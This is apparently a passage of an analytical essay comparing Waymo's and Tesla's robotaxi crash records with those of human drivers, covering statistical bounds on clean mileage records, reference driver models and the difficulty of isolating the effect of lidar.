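Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. These include crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo from behind, which better sensors can do little to prevent. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), an early company paper covering 6.1 million test miles, described only one collision in which a Waymo rear-ended another vehicle, and that collision was simulated.

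The pedestrian and cyclist rows matter most for comparing vision because drivers are most likely to overlook these people. But a sober driver who never speeds would also hit fewer of them, so the drop from 158 to 16 can't all be due to better vision.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars with the mix among human drivers, so it doesn't depend on mileage figures. Intersection crashes make up a smaller share of the driverless cars' crashes, as we would expect if driverless cars reduce intersection crashes by more than crashes in general. The method can't show whether either group crashes more often.

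### Objections and replies

Waymo evaluates its own safety record using mileage it supplies and crash reports it files. However, NHTSA can investigate missing reports, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, also ran its own study over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the result as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

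This study has also met with scepticism. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complained that crash data on driverless cars is much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests that the advantage did not hold in every city. Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes, so the comparison there may depend on which crashes one counts.

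Insurance claims are a further check, because the people who file them have no reason to protect Waymo. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers, and 90% fewer than those driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment. So the age of people's cars explains little of the gap.

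A harder objection is that the human average includes drivers who are drunk, asleep or texting. Waymo replies that its cars replace the average driver, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. To match Waymo, a careful driver would need to have about 82% fewer injury crashes than the average driver. Some people may well do that, but probably not most.

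Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers a limited range of conditions. The benchmark leaves out freeways, and the cities have almost no snow. Waymo also doesn't adjust for time of day, although its researchers found that crash rates are higher late at night. Analysts also note, according to Quartz, that the cars use only roads the company has mapped in advance. Restricting the benchmark to the same places makes the comparison fair there, but doesn't make the result apply to snowy rural roads.

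Waymo's cars haven't yet driven enough miles to compare their death rate with that of human drivers. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles, and at that rate there would be about three deaths over all the miles Waymo has driven. For this reason, the company doesn't publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes.

Critics also point to the staff who help the cars remotely. A Waymo can request information from a person when it encounters something confusing. Waymo replies that this has always been part of the design and that an outside auditor has reviewed the programme. The crash rate is still a valid measure of road safety with this help included, but the help complicates a comparison of human and machine vision, because a person may be doing some of the interpreting in the strangest scenes.

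Robotaxis are often empty between passengers, which could lower their injury rate even if they crashed just as often. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes.

### Why Tesla's driverless miles settle little

In July 2026, Tesla's head of AI told investors that the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles in all, but The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* reports that most of those miles were driven with a safety monitor in the car.

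Suppose the 380,000 miles really included no serious crash. If the true rate is *λ* crashes per million miles, the chance of seeing none in *N* million miles is e^(−*λN*). That chance falls to 5% when *λN* is about 3, so the 95% upper bound is

*λ* ≤ 3/*N* = 3/0.38 ≈ 8 per million miles

Human drivers have about 0.17 serious-injury crashes per million miles in the parts of Austin where Waymo drives. An average driver would have a 94% chance of covering the same distance without such a crash, so a clean record is almost no evidence of how safe the car is. The record is compatible with a perfect car, but also with a crash rate more than 40 times as high as the human one.

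By the same formula, a company would need about 18 million driverless miles without a serious-injury crash to show with 95% confidence that its cars' rate is below 0.17 per million miles. If one such crash occurred, it would need about 28 million miles.

Tesla's mileage has grown quickly since July. *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) reported the first million in early September. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a newsletter critical of the company, put the total at nearly 2 million by the end of that month. It counted 24 driverless crashes in NHTSA's files, one of which put somebody in hospital. Driverless crashes began to appear in those files in May, at about three a month, so Tesla's claim in July depended on what it considered notable.

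One crash in 2 million miles is a rate of 0.5 per million, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 2.8. The human rate of 0.17 is inside that interval, so the data don't support the newsletter's headline any better than they support Tesla. The comparison is also inexact because a hospital visit is not quite the same as a serious injury in a police report. The 24 crashes make about 12 per million miles, well above the national 3.3, but that compares reports of minor contact with police records.

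On 2 December Tesla announced a newer, larger figure of 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, noted that Tesla hadn't explained whether that includes supervised miles. Even if every mile were driverless and free of serious crashes, the upper bound on the serious-crash rate would be 0.3 per million miles, still above the human rate.

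Crash totals can mix driverless service with tests that have a driver on board. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, reported eight crashes in the first two months of service for the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four of them happened in driverless service, at about 8 km/h or less. The two with reported injuries happened in higher-speed tests with a test driver.

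The newsletter Motorhead found five Tesla robotaxi crashes in which a remote operator was steering, three of them since Tesla removed its monitors. In four of the five, the car had already stopped or couldn't continue by itself. These crashes presumably reflect how a person drives through the car's cameras, with some delay. Motorhead found no crashes with a remote operator steering in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company.

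Tesla's much larger supervised mileage can't fill the gap. The company advertises about nine times fewer major collisions with Full Self-Driving than with human drivers, but a human driver is also watching the road in those cars. The average also shifts with the mix of roads, even if the software stays the same, and city streets made up 42% of the miles in Tesla's October report, up from 36% a year earlier. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes redactions in federal records that limit what the public can learn about deaths with the system engaged.

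### Reference driver models

Crash rates need millions of miles. A reference driver model, a calculated driver who serves as a standard, can say something about a single crash. Waymo's is called NIEON, short for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". It is always sober and always looking at the hazard, which no real person manages. A test with it goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers reconstruct a real crash, with the positions, paths and speeds of everyone involved.
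2. They replace one of the drivers with the model, at the same place and speed.
3. The model starts to respond after a delay that depends on how quickly the surprising evidence builds up, as in the timing work by Engström and colleagues.
4. It then brakes or swerves about as hard as real drivers do in emergencies.
5. The simulation shows whether the crash still happens, at what speed, and with what risk of serious injury.
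6. The engineers run the same crash with Waymo's software in place of the model.

Waymo's first study of this kind used fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and didn't yet include the model. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, for example by running a red light. That is unsurprising, since a car that obeys traffic lights doesn't start that sort of crash. When the software replaced the other driver, it had to respond to somebody else's mistake, and it avoided 82% of the crashes.

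In 2022, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo tested a model of an attentive driver on a small set of reconstructed fatal crashes, again in the role of the responding driver. The model avoided 62.5% of the crashes and cut the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's software avoided 75% and cut the risk by 93%. The software's lead over the model was much smaller than its lead over the average driver, and in a set this small, the difference in crashes avoided is only one or two. Waymo developed both the software and the driver model.

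Whether a self-driving car is judged better or worse than human drivers can depend on the standard of comparison. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the car brakes at 7 m/s² whether a human or a computer is driving.

| Driver | Delay before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distracted person | 2.5 seconds | hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h |
| Slow machine | 1.2 seconds | hits at 31 km/h |
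| Attentive person | 1 second | hits at 22 km/h |
| Fast machine | 0.5 seconds | stops in time |

A self-driving car that reacts faster than a distracted driver but slower than an attentive one could reduce injuries if many of the drivers it replaces are distracted. A court might still reasonably ask why it hit somebody harder than a careful driver would have. Both conclusions can be correct, because the average driver is the right standard for judging the effect on public health, while the attentive driver is the better standard for judging whether a particular crash was acceptable.

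A comparison with the attentive model doesn't account for slowing down early, as the Santa Monica crash showed. Crash rates do reflect that kind of caution, but they can't be used to explain any single crash.

### Why crash records can't isolate the sensors

A difference in crash rates between Waymo and Tesla doesn't prove that lidar works or that it's unnecessary, because the fleets also differ in their software, maps, service areas, driving rules and remote staff. Any of these could explain a lower crash rate.

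A few years ago, Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, both ran driverless cars in San Francisco with similar kinds of sensors (cameras, lidar and radar). Yet *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports a higher crash rate for Cruise than for Waymo, based on about 1 million miles driven by Waymo and 750,000 by Cruise.

Waymo's own figures can't show how much each sensor contributes either, because they combine results from every generation of its hardware and software, and all of them used lidar.

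A test of how much the sensors matter would compare the full system with an equally well-trained camera-only version and keep everything else the same. Unplugging the lidar from the existing software would be unfair, because a network that learned to rely on lidar will do badly without it. The camera-only version should also get whatever extra cameras its designers want. The company would assign cars to the two versions at random and run both groups on the same streets at the same times, with the same maps and remote help.

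The distances involved are discouraging. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two crash rates *r*₁ and *r*₂, each fleet needs roughly

miles = 7.84 × (*r*₁ + *r*₂)/(*r*₁ − *r*₂)²

with the rates and the answer in millions of miles. If the full system has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and the camera-only one has half as many again, each fleet needs about 117 million miles. Waymo drove about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June, so the two fleets together would take its entire operation more than a year. To detect a doubling of the rate of serious-injury crashes, each would need about 2 billion miles.

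Minor crashes are more frequent, so they would give an answer sooner, as Waymo's researchers explained in 2020, but a sensor that prevents them may not prevent deaths. Once the company suspected which fleet was weaker, it would also be hard to justify putting the public in it. A realistic test would therefore happen mostly off the road. The company would feed the detection delays from recorded drives into closed-loop simulations to see how many near misses become collisions. It could then run matched fleets on real streets to check whether the simulations had correctly predicted the minor crashes.
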